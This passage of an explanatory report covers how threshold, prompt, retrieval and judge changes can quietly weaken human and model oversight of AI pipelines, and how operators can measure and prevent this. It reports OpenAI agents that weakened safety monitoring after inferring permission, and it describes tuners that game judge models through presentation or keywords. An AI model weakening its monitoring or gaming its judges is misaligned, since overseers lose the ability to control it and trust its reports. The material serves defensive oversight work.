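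*A postmortem of three recent issues* gives strong evidence that the load-balancing change enlarged the fault, because Anthropic could count the misrouted requests. The evidence for how much of users' dissatisfaction came from this fault is weaker, because all three issues overlapped. Comparing complaints across platforms would have been useful. The postmortem reports that less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud were misrouted, so complaints from users there would more likely have had another cause.

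An operator can keep people from mistaking a scoring change for a decline or improvement in the models. For example, Arena changed how it scores AI agents' reliability on the command line (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The new score counts failures per call, so a session without failures now helps a model. This change to the scoring standard was a direct change to the checker, and many models' scores moved although the models hadn't changed. Arena announced the change and planned to publish older results recalculated under the new rule, which would let people compare models over time.

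### What a case can show about cause and intent

Showing that a setting caused an effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Elzayn and colleagues could estimate this from the random audits. Meta's figures only compare one quarter with another, so any event or labelling change in between could also explain a difference. A company could get better evidence by applying a new threshold to a random half of cases and keeping the old one for the rest.

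Intent is harder to establish. A developer who tests 27 versions to find the best model leaves the same public record as one who tests them to get a lucky score. In the tax case, the IRS selected returns automatically and without data on race, so it probably didn't treat identical returns differently by race. The study didn't examine how officials chose to pursue credit errors, though low audit costs are one possible reason.

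Meta's internal 2019 review is evidence that some people at the company understood the favouritism two years before the public did. It doesn't prove that anyone created the list to weaken enforcement, and Meta said the purpose was to prevent wrongful removals. The Oversight Board inferred from who was on the list and how the program worked that it appeared more directly structured to serve business concerns. But an organisation that knows about an effect and keeps the setting can no longer call the effect an accident.

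An operator's own account also calls for some caution. Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load, and its detailed timeline is consistent with an accident. But readers must rely on records Anthropic selected, much as the reviewer in the persuasion model relies on a test someone else chose.

These cases can't show how common such effects are. They became public through a government order, a leak, a competitor's investigation, users' complaints and companies' own reports. A change that hides faults from reviewers without upsetting anyone is much less likely to become public. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent large systems and effects that outsiders could notice.

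In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. According to ABC News, the company suggested that this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. This is closer to direct interference than the other cases because the agents changed the monitoring itself, while the tax officials, Arena's developers and Meta's engineers mostly changed what the checkers received. Unlike in those cases, it is also doubtful that the agents had permission, since they inferred it from instructions about something else.

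## Measuring what a settings change did to oversight

Outsiders who studied the IRS or Meta could only estimate what would have happened under different settings. An operator with a complete log can often work it out directly by applying the old and new settings to the same cases.

### Replaying one day's cases

For the threshold change in the earlier example, a replay has four steps:

1. Take the log of one day's 10,000 cases, including each case's risk score.
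2. Apply both thresholds to the scores and list the cases that each would send to review.
3. Compare the lists. The 200 cases that score at least 0.80 but less than 0.85 appear only on the first.
4. Have people label those 200 cases carefully. They find 20 faulty ones.

The engineer can now compare the 200 reviews saved with the about 16 additional faults missed, which the dashboard didn't allow. Nobody has to label the other 9,800 cases, because changing the threshold doesn't affect how they are handled.

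The count of 20 is exact for that day, apart from labelling mistakes. Other days will differ, and a sample of 200 cases like these is compatible with a long-run average of 13 to 30 faults a day (95% interval), so it is worth replaying several days, including busy ones.

Changes to retrieval or prompts require rerunning part of the pipeline. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. The tool can then replay a run, taking some steps from the record and running others live with new code. To test a retrieval threshold, an operator would take the working model's output from the record, run the retriever with the new threshold and send the resulting case file to the judge.

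The changed step and the later steps that depend on it have to run live. Chawla and Koul tested this on six recorded failures. A replay that took every step from the record rejected both the faulty code and the corrected code, because the corrected step never ran. Running that step live distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code in all six cases. The tests used simulated models and failures the researchers had constructed, so they show that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would find in practice.

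*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar replay for an agent's past investigations. The software reruns an investigation with a new model or prompt, using the recorded tool results, and compares the new verdict with the original.

### Sampling the unreviewed cases

An operator without a usable log can label a random sample of unreviewed cases before and after the change. The fault rate among them rises from 30 in 9,500 (0.32%) to 50 in 9,700 (0.52%). Such a small difference takes a very large sample to detect. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

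n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of labels needed in each period, p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates, and p̄ is their average. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.960. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, z₂ is 0.842. With p₁ = 0.003158 and p₂ = 0.005155:

n ≈ (0.1783 + 0.0766)² / 0.001997² ≈ 16,300

That is more than all the unreviewed cases in a day. Reviewers who handle 500 cases a day would need about a month to label each sample, and the comparison would still rest on only about 51 faults in the first sample and 84 in the second. The replay needed 200 labels because it covered only the cases that the change affected.

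The calculation also assumes perfect labels. If the labellers, like the reviewers, caught 80% of faults and wrongly rejected 5% of sound cases, most of the "faults" they found would be false alarms, and the required sample would grow to about 350,000 per period. A second, more careful check of every rejected case would bring it back to about 20,400.

Random sampling is still worth doing on a smaller scale because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to replay. Roughly 350 labels per period should be enough to detect a rise from 0.32% to 3%, although the formula is crude when the expected number of faults is so low. If the operator uses the labels to choose a new threshold, it needs fresh labels to evaluate that threshold, as in the lung cancer study by Li and colleagues.

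### When replay fails

A replay uses cases logged under the old setting and assumes that the same cases would have arrived under the new one. This assumption fails when the change affects later inputs. For example, people who submit faulty cases may learn which kinds no longer get reviewed and submit more of them. If developers train the working model on reviewers' corrections, having fewer corrections will also change the next version of the model.

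*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) analyses the same problem in tests that score a robot against a recording of human behaviour. Such tests assume that the robot stays in situations like those in the recording and that the person's goals don't change in response to the robot. In real use, one mistake can put the robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another, so the gap between the test and reality grows.

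The threshold replay also can't show whether reviewers will do better with 300 cases than with 500. That requires a live test. Splitting the cases at random between the two thresholds won't work if the same reviewers handle both groups, because the lighter load will affect their work on both. Alternating the thresholds from week to week would help, though not with slow effects such as people learning what gets through.

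In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well replay predicts what happens after a change. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, kept the beginning of each, and had a different model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates after that model's release.

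When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its worst forecast was for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

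To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Neither the model nor the traffic had changed, so any difference from the actual rates had to come from the replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. An oversight team can run the same check by first replaying a day under its current settings. If the replay doesn't reproduce that day's queue, its predictions for a new threshold aren't reliable.

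Replay also tends to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million.

### Separating better work from better-looking work

A crossed replay separates a prompt edit's effect on the work from its effect on presentation. The operator runs the same cases under the old and new prompts, prepares each output in both the old and the new presentation, and sends all four versions to the same judge. The table shows the share of outputs that the judge passes, with invented numbers:

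| | Old presentation | New presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Old output | 70% | 82% |
| New output | 73% | 84% |

Most of the rise from 70% to 84% comes from the new presentation. In the crossed replay, the new presentation adds 12 points with the old output and 11 with the new, an average of 11.5. The new output adds 3 points under the old presentation and 2 under the new, an average of 2.5. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would show only the total rise of 14 points.

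This doesn't show that the new presentation is harmful, since the judge may have been rejecting sound work before. To find out, the operator has to label the outputs and compare the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate in all four cells.

The hardest part is changing the presentation without changing the content. This is easy when the presentation is a separate attachment. Chen and colleagues, for example, generated their accounts of the work from templates, so everything else the judge saw stayed identical. When the difference is in the prose itself, a person or a model has to rewrite the answer, and someone should check that the rewrite changed no facts.

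A few test pairs can show how strongly a judge responds to presentation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses pairs with the same content in which only one answer has citation-like formatting, so the right verdict is a tie. Other pairs set a better plain answer against a worse one with citations. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges that return probabilities instead of text and found that rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

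*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) counts a judge as the same only if its model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser and serving system are all unchanged. The operator should also mix the four versions instead of running one after another. Otherwise a server fault like Anthropic's could affect only one version and look like an effect of presentation.

Besides pass rates, the operator should count how many more verdicts flip after the settings change than flip when the same prompt is run twice, which is the baseline Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. To check whether this excess could be chance, Lukassen and colleagues randomly swap the repeated and altered runs within each item 10,000 times and count how often the excess is at least as large as the one they observed. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above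 five verdicts in 100. At 300 reviewed cases a day, that margin would allow 15 extra changed verdicts a day, so an operator may want a stricter one.

### Measuring sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a checker judges the same 200 faulty and 200 sound cases under both settings. With the hit and false-alarm rates from the earlier example, the 95% margin of error is about 0.35 for d' and 0.18 for the criterion, c. This sample is large enough to detect the shift in c from 0.40 to 0.80 in the earlier example of smoother presentation.

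Accuracy does not always reveal such a shift. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared different prompts and rating scales for ten reasoning models. These choices rarely affected accuracy, but more detailed prompts made judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points when they classified answers as right or wrong. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly found that changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d' by only 0.16. It concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a team must remeasure it after editing the prompt, even if the model is the same.

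A change in d' can also be misleading. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment that told 31 airport screeners to flag bags more readily. Their d' fell, although a better measure showed no loss of ability:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. When s is 1, dₐ equals d'. In baggage screening, s is about 0.5 to 0.6, possibly because some threats are much harder to see than others.

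Faulty cases in an oversight pipeline may vary in the same way. Suppose s is 0.6 and a reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound cases. After becoming stricter, the reviewer catches 89% and wrongly rejects 15%. d' falls from 2.49 to 2.24, while dₐ stays at 2.22. Someone who saw only d' would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become worse at telling faulty work from sound work. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ alongside d'. For other tasks, a team can estimate s by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict.

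### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that the operator mixes in with real cases to test the checkers. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's baggage. The system records the share of inserted threats that each screener finds and gives the screener frequent feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

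The hit rate measures the right skill only if screeners look for threats and not for signs that an image is fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for instance because an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% when the threat was inserted among loose items in a tray but only 8% when it was inserted into a bag.

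Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would find, but is still useful for comparing screeners. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the others would be (88 − 34) / 66, or about 82%. Screeners could find an even smaller share of real threats if attackers hide them better than the software does.

What the seeds measure depends on where an operator inserts them. Seeds placed directly in the review queue test only the reviewers' judgement. In the example, reviewers would find 80% of them at either threshold, so these seeds would not reveal the loss. Seeds inserted before risk scoring also test whether faulty cases are selected for review, and the share found would fall from 56% to 40%. By the formula above, about 150 such seeds per period would be enough to detect the fall. But the seeds have to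 receive the same risk scores as real faults. If they are too obvious, they will all score above 0.85 and reach reviewers at both thresholds.

Models can recognise artificial cases too. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions. Real cases with confirmed faults are therefore likely to make better seeds than invented ones, although they include only the kinds of fault that someone has already found.

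Seeds also make faults more common in the queue. Airports want this because people miss rare targets more often (the prevalence effect), but it means the hit rate may be higher with seeds than without them.

### What appeals can prove

Appeals provide evidence without extra sampling, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that appeal records can nevertheless prove that moderation quality fell below a stated level. Suppose a platform automatically removes D posts and restores R of them after appeals. The number of wrongful removals, F, must then satisfy

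F ≥ (1 − ε)R

where ε is the share of restorations that do not reflect a real mistake, such as those made out of goodwill. If the platform has promised that at most a share b of its removals will be wrong, it has broken that promise whenever

(1 − ε)R / D > b

For example, if a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and restores 47,000, up to 4.7% of its removals were provably wrong, compared with a promised maximum of 3%. The platform missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the restorations were not real corrections. The result depends on four conditions:

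- Each restoration belongs to one of the D removals, and none counts twice.
- The second review used the same evidence, rules and standard as the first.
- The value used for ε is at least as high as the true share.
- The platform set b in advance for this group of removals, independently of the appeal results.

Outsiders often can't check the last condition. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy, but not to declare a target beforehand.

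The inequality gives only a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. The same 47,000 restorations could come from 50,000 wrongful removals or 300,000, depending on how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded. A result within the target therefore doesn't show that quality was good, and a platform could keep its figure low by granting fewer appeals.

For a review threshold, the more useful records are complaints about cases that the system let through. If the operator confirms C missed faults from complaints, and at most a share δ of those confirmations are mistaken, it missed at least (1 − δ)C faults. Suppose an operator promised that at most 0.35% of unreviewed cases would be faulty. In 30 days at the new threshold, it lets through 291,000 unreviewed cases, of which 1,500 are faulty. If it confirms 1,200 faults from complaints and all the confirmations are correct, the rate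 is at least 0.41%. The operator has broken its promise unless more than 15% of the confirmations are mistaken. If it confirms only 450, the minimum is 0.15%, which is too low to show whether it kept its promise.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that an operator can't reliably detect poor quality by comparing restorations with a random audit's upper limit on wrongful removals. When quality falls, an accurate audit's upper limit rises too, so restorations exceed it no more often than the audit's own error rate, such as 2.5%. When they do exceed it, that points to a problem with the audit or the records. The researchers work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical, with no tests on a platform's data.

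### What to report for each change

For each settings change, an operator should report the following under the old and new settings, along with the number of labels used for each estimate. The figures in brackets are for the threshold change from 0.80 to 0.85.

- Coverage (5% before, 3% after).
- Faults among released cases, meaning the share of cases released without review that are faulty (0.32% before, 0.52% after).
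- Sensitivity, d', on a fixed set of labelled cases (2.49 at both thresholds).
- Criterion, c, on the same set (0.40 at both thresholds).
- Verdict flips above the repeat baseline, counted separately for passes that become rejections and rejections that become passes (none expected, because the threshold doesn't change how a case looks to reviewers).

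## Closing the paths, and what it costs

No single remedy protects every step of the oversight pipeline, so an operator has to combine several. Most remedies take reviewers' time or make the system slower to change.

### Keeping the tuner away from the case file

An operator can save a copy of each case for review before a tunable component can alter it. When the working model produces an output, the software saves the raw text where the tuner can't write, and reviewers and judges work from that copy. Later changes to a display template or an automatic summary then can't alter what they see. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes a safeguard against changes to information between its production and its review. It suggests a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the text that no longer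 matches if someone edits it.

The copy protects an output only after the model has written it. A prompt edit can change how the model writes, so the copy preserves any confident tone the new prompt produced. Another program could rewrite every output in a plain, fixed style before the judge sees it, but the rewriting might also remove facts the judge needs.

The operator can use separate retrieval settings for review, so that tuning the customers' search for speed doesn't remove passages from the judge's case file. This requires a second search for every reviewed case and someone to maintain the second retrieval threshold. The judge may also receive a document that the working model never received, and penalize the model for not using it.

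The tuner should not be able to write to the queue, the display template or the log. Capabilities, Hardy's remedy, can enforce this. The log is the easiest of the three to overlook. NIST's catalogue allows organisations to let chosen staff limit logging to save resources. If the people who tune the router can also do this, they could stop the log from recording the risk scores that a replay needs, so the oversight team should control the logging settings.

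Full records take longer to read than summaries. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the full log added 23 seconds to the median decision. At 500 cases a day, that would come to about 3.2 hours of extra reading. The full log also led volunteers to approve fewer unsafe requests, so the extra time may be worthwhile.

These measures don't close the selection path, because the router still has to read the threshold.

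### Reviews that no setting can move

An operator can limit what a routing change can hide by reserving some reviews for randomly selected cases. When a case arrives, a separate program decides whether to select it before the router scores it, using random numbers that neither the engineers nor the AI system can predict. The selected cases also need fixed retrieval settings and a fixed presentation, because changes to either could still influence the verdicts.

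Suppose the operator in the earlier example reserves 50 of the 500 daily reviews for randomly chosen cases and keeps the threshold at 0.80. The 50 lowest-scoring cases then drop out of the queue. If they resemble the other cases that score between 0.80 and 0.85, five are faulty and reviewers would have caught four. The 50 random cases reviewed each day contain only about one fault every two days. The operator therefore loses between three and four caught faults a day, or about 6% of the 56 that reviewers used to catch.

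In return, no permitted configuration change can lower a case's chance of review below 0.5%. After 30 days the operator has 1,500 randomly chosen cases with about 15 faults, enough to estimate that the overall fault rate is between roughly 0.6% and 1.6%. A surge in faults would show up quickly in this sample, even if every faulty case had a low risk score.

A random share this small is much worse at revealing a modest change. When the threshold rises to 0.85, another 20 faulty cases a day escape ordinary review, and the draw picks one of them about every ten days. Detecting the fall in the overall catch rate requires about 150 known faults from each period, and at one fault every two days, the draw would need ten months to collect that many.

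The operator can find faults faster by sampling high-scoring cases more often, as Pinterest does, while keeping a minimum chance of selection for every case. The risk score then affects the sample again, so the software has to record each case's chance of selection and correct the estimates for it.

The same reviewers still handle both the ordinary queue and the random cases. If a routing change fills the ordinary queue with difficult cases, reviewers may be tired when they reach the random ones. They could review the random cases first, but that would shift the fatigue to the ordinary ones.

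### A fixed judge, and how it goes stale

Keeping a fixed version of the judge prevents casual edits from shifting its standard. The version should cover the model, the prompt, the rubric and the case format, and the software should store the version number with every verdict. NIST's catalogue calls such a specification a baseline configuration. Staff document it, review it formally and keep earlier versions so they can restore them.

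Fixing the judge's version makes verdicts from different months easier to compare, but a change to selection or evidence can still alter the verdicts by changing what reaches the judge.

The main objection to freezing a check is that it becomes outdated. New kinds of fault appear that the rubric doesn't cover, and vendors retire the models that judges run on. A tuner that works against the same judge for months also has more time to learn what the judge rewards, like the tuner that learned to use keywords the judge scored highly.

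Scheduled updates address much of this objection if someone who isn't responsible for the system's performance figures approves them. During each update, the old and new judges should assess the same cases for a while. If the old judge passes 80% of them and the new one passes 76%, the operator will know that the four-point difference comes from the change of judge and not from a decline in the work. Running both judges for two weeks every quarter would add about 15% to the yearly cost of judging.

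With quarterly updates, a new kind of fault could go unnoticed for up to three months, so the operator needs a faster way to make urgent corrections. If teams use it every week, though, the judge is effectively no longer fixed.

### Testing a change before it lasts

An acceptance test replays recorded cases under a proposed change and blocks the change if the results get worse. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested this on AI agents that write rules for their own future behaviour. Their harness, a layer of software around the agent, works in four steps:

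1. After each turn, language models score the agent's progress. The harness reacts if a score stops improving while still low, or falls more than 0.15 below its best level.
2. If more detailed scores confirm a failure, the harness saves the session for replay and leaves the agent a notice.
3. The agent reads the notice and writes a rule meant to prevent the failure. The rule applies provisionally.
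4. A gate outside the agent replays up to three failures and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions with scores worth preserving. The rule stays only if it raises the target score by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and lowers no measured score by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

The agent cannot edit the judges, the gate, the recorded cases or the record of accepted rules.

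The researchers ran four models with and without the harness on app-based office work, command-line tasks and customer service for an airline and a shop, which gave 16 matched pairs of runs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay decided the outcome for about 800:

| Result of the replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the failure and broke nothing in the replayed cases | 420 | Accepted |
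| Fixed the failure but made a protected case worse | 211 | Rejected |
| Did not fix the failure | 172 | Rejected |

Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) fixed the problem the agent wrote them to fix but broke something else. They made up a third of all the rules that fixed their target. A team that checked only whether each fix worked would have kept them.

This is good evidence that a change can look like an improvement and still do damage elsewhere, but the exact share is uncertain. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so some drops of 0.05 may be due to chance, and the researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would agree with the first. The gate also replayed at most two protected cases at a time, so it probably accepted some harmful rules.

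The evidence that the gate improves the agents' work is weaker. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. In the clearer of those two, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. No runs let agents keep every rule they wrote, so the rules alone, without the gate, could account for the gains.

When replay was impossible, the gate checked whether the failure returned in the next three sessions. This test included no protected cases. It was the only test available for the command-line tasks, where the gate rejected no rules.

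Rules that pass individually can also do harm together. In one series of office tasks, the agent's collection grew from an average of 13 rules in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent went from 0.017 ahead of the agent without the harness to 0.016 behind it. A separate check replayed recorded failures under the whole collection, but it was designed to detect drops of at least 0.05 in single cases and missed small declines spread over many tasks. An operator who tests settings changes one at a time faces the same problem. Comparing each new configuration with a fixed starting point, as well as with the previous one, would help reveal a slow decline.

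The harness also distorted the judges' scoring. During development, the judges marked the agent down for using tools that the harness provided for reading notices and rules. They blamed these calls in 14% of a sample of their explanations, and 31 scores of zero were spurious. After the researchers told the judges to treat the calls as neutral, the judges blamed them in 0.17% of 4,800 sampled explanations, and one spurious zero remained.

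Here an oversight tool itself created an indirect path by changing the log that the judges read. A strictly frozen judge prompt would have preserved the error. Anyone who adds monitoring to a pipeline should therefore read a sample of the judges' reasons afterwards.

Tayebati and colleagues report that tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long with the harness, mainly because the agent had to wait for the judges after every turn. Spending rose 72%, from $177 to $304. The delay matters most for an agent that changes its own rules in the middle of a task. It matters less for an engineer who changes a review threshold once a month, because the engineer can run the replay overnight.

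The study assumes that the agent isn't adversarial. The harness doesn't defend against an agent that manipulates the judges, stores its changes elsewhere or writes a rule whose harm the scores don't measure. The results therefore apply best to careless changes. An optimiser that can submit many proposals may learn which cases the gate replays, so an operator should keep those cases secret and replace them regularly.

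The harness's scores measured how well the agent did its tasks, but a gate for settings changes needs to measure how well review works. Its protected cases should include faulty work that review has caught, and the test should check that each case still reaches a reviewer with its evidence. In the threshold example, 20 of the 70 faulty cases drop out of the queue. If two protected cases were chosen at random from those 70, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them drops out. With ten cases, the chance would be 97%.

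A gate that allowed no additional missed faults would block almost every increase in a review threshold, including sensible ones. The operator therefore has to set an allowance, such as five more missed faults a day. The change from 0.80 to 0.85 would then fail, because reviewers would miss 16 more. To set the allowance, the operator has to decide how many missed faults to accept for each review saved.

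### Removing the reward for an easier review

When an automatic tuner makes the changes, its designers can also remove its incentive to choose ones that lead to a more lenient review. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to train a system without giving it credit for effects along a chosen path. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if its proper state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A user's political beliefs are one example, and the selection of cases for review could be another.

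The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

Here a is the action being considered, ā is the default action, Z_ā is the state of the delicate part under the default action, and U is the utility. The action still gets credit for everything it achieves by other routes.

The tuner described earlier raised the review threshold to get fewer rejections. If the default is 0.80, the path-specific score uses the queue that 0.80 would produce, whichever threshold the tuner picks. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85 then get the same score, so the tuner has no incentive to choose the higher one. But someone else has to set the threshold, because its only effect is on which items are selected for review, and the score holds that selection fixed and so can't show which threshold is best.

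The method is more useful for tuning prompts, because a new prompt can improve the work as well as its appearance. In the crossed replay described earlier, a tuner with a path-specific objective would get credit only for the three points that the new output added under the old presentation, not the full 14-point rise.

The researchers tried the method in two simulations. In the simpler one, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long route for a reward of 1, or push a person off a short path into a river for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent trained to treat the person's position as delicate takes the long route, but if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then uses the short path. A prompt tuner could behave similarly. It would have no incentive to weaken review, but if an engineer weakened review for another reason, it might exploit the change.

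The other simulation modelled a system that recommends articles to users, whose tastes drift towards whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift with little effect on recommendation accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when the system chose articles at random. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. A review queue isn't stable, because an engineer who only wants to save money can raise the threshold and hide 20 faults a day.

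Path-specific training also depends on a correct causal graph. Suppose the designers hold selection, evidence and presentation at their defaults but forget that long answers tire reviewers. Their graph then has no arrow from answer length to reviewer fatigue, so the tuner can still gain by producing longer answers.

Even with a correct graph, the effects can be hard to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step. Replaying a single day covers only one step, so if reviewers' corrections also train the next version of the model, the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A simpler approximation is to score the tuner with a frozen judge on a fixed set of cases, much like the frozen models of users' preferences that Farquhar and colleagues treat as a special case of their method.

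Engineers have performance targets instead of a training objective. If their manager judges them by the number of rejected cases, they have much the same incentive as the tuner.

### Who has to approve a change

Accountants had rules against this kind of conflict long before computers. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson applied two of them to computer security. The first requires people to change important data only through programs that keep it consistent. The second, separation of duty, bars any one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive process. In a purchase, for example, different people order the goods, confirm their arrival and authorise the payment. Likewise, whoever certifies a program may not also run it.

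In an oversight pipeline, the engineer who proposes a threshold would need approval from someone responsible for review. This stops an engineer acting alone from weakening review, but not two people who agree to do it. It also fails if the approver has too little information. In the threshold example, both would see a dashboard on which every measure had improved, and both would probably approve. The approver needs the replay results, including the faults among cases that nobody reviewed.

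Separation of duty also slows changes down. A tuner that adjusts a threshold every hour would need 24 approvals a day, and whoever reviewed the requests would soon stop reading them carefully.

NIST's catalogue of controls requires organisations to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it, including how it might affect other controls. An optional addition requires them to check afterwards that the affected controls still produce the desired outcome. Another requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to chosen components. A third puts security and privacy staff on the board that approves changes, because configuration changes "can have unintended side effects".

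This nearly covers changes that affect oversight only indirectly. If an organisation lists human review as a security or privacy control, it should analyse how a threshold change would affect that review. But each organisation decides which types of change need formal approval, and it may leave out a setting that engineers adjust every day. Human review of the quality of loan decisions or software may also fall outside security and privacy.

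NIST published the current release of the catalogue, 5.2.0, in August 2025. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* uses that release to apply the controls to companies that sell cloud services to the US government. It refers providers to a separate set of rules on giving notice of significant changes.

More specific guidance for AI is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It extends the impact analysis to the data pipeline, the software and the model's behaviour, but doesn't mention the people who review the outputs. Raising a review threshold leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so an analyst who followed the outline could still miss the effect on oversight. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's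 page under its new name, still offered the January outline in October 2026, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA first completed this guidance in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and issued the current version in August 2025.

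The guidance isn't binding, and its impact assessment is about the safety and effectiveness of the device. A plan could cover a change to the cutoff that determines which scans a second radiologist reads, if the manufacturer includes it as a change to the device. But a hospital that rearranges its own reading queue isn't modifying the device under that plan, even if the effect on patients is the same.

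The format would still suit an oversight pipeline. An operator could approve a threshold range of 0.75 to 0.90 in advance, provided a replay of recent cases shows no more than five additional missed faults a day. An automatic tuner could then work within the plan at any hour, and people would have to approve only the changes that fail the test.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule of the four. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output properly, override it and stop the system, and they should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider's original assessment did not foresee. The change must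 also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment.

Effective human oversight is one of those requirements, so on a plain reading, a settings change that stopped people from overseeing a system effectively could count as a substantial modification even if the model stayed the same. Of the rules discussed here, this one covers indirect effects most directly. But the Act sets no minimum share of cases that people must review, so it is unclear whether moving a threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would count. A provider can also avoid the question by including the whole range of thresholds in its original assessment. Article 14 concerns oversight by people, so it may not cover a change that misleads only a judge model.

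These obligations do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have the technical standards and guidelines before the rules began. Those standards and guidelines could settle how much a change must weaken human review before it counts as substantial.
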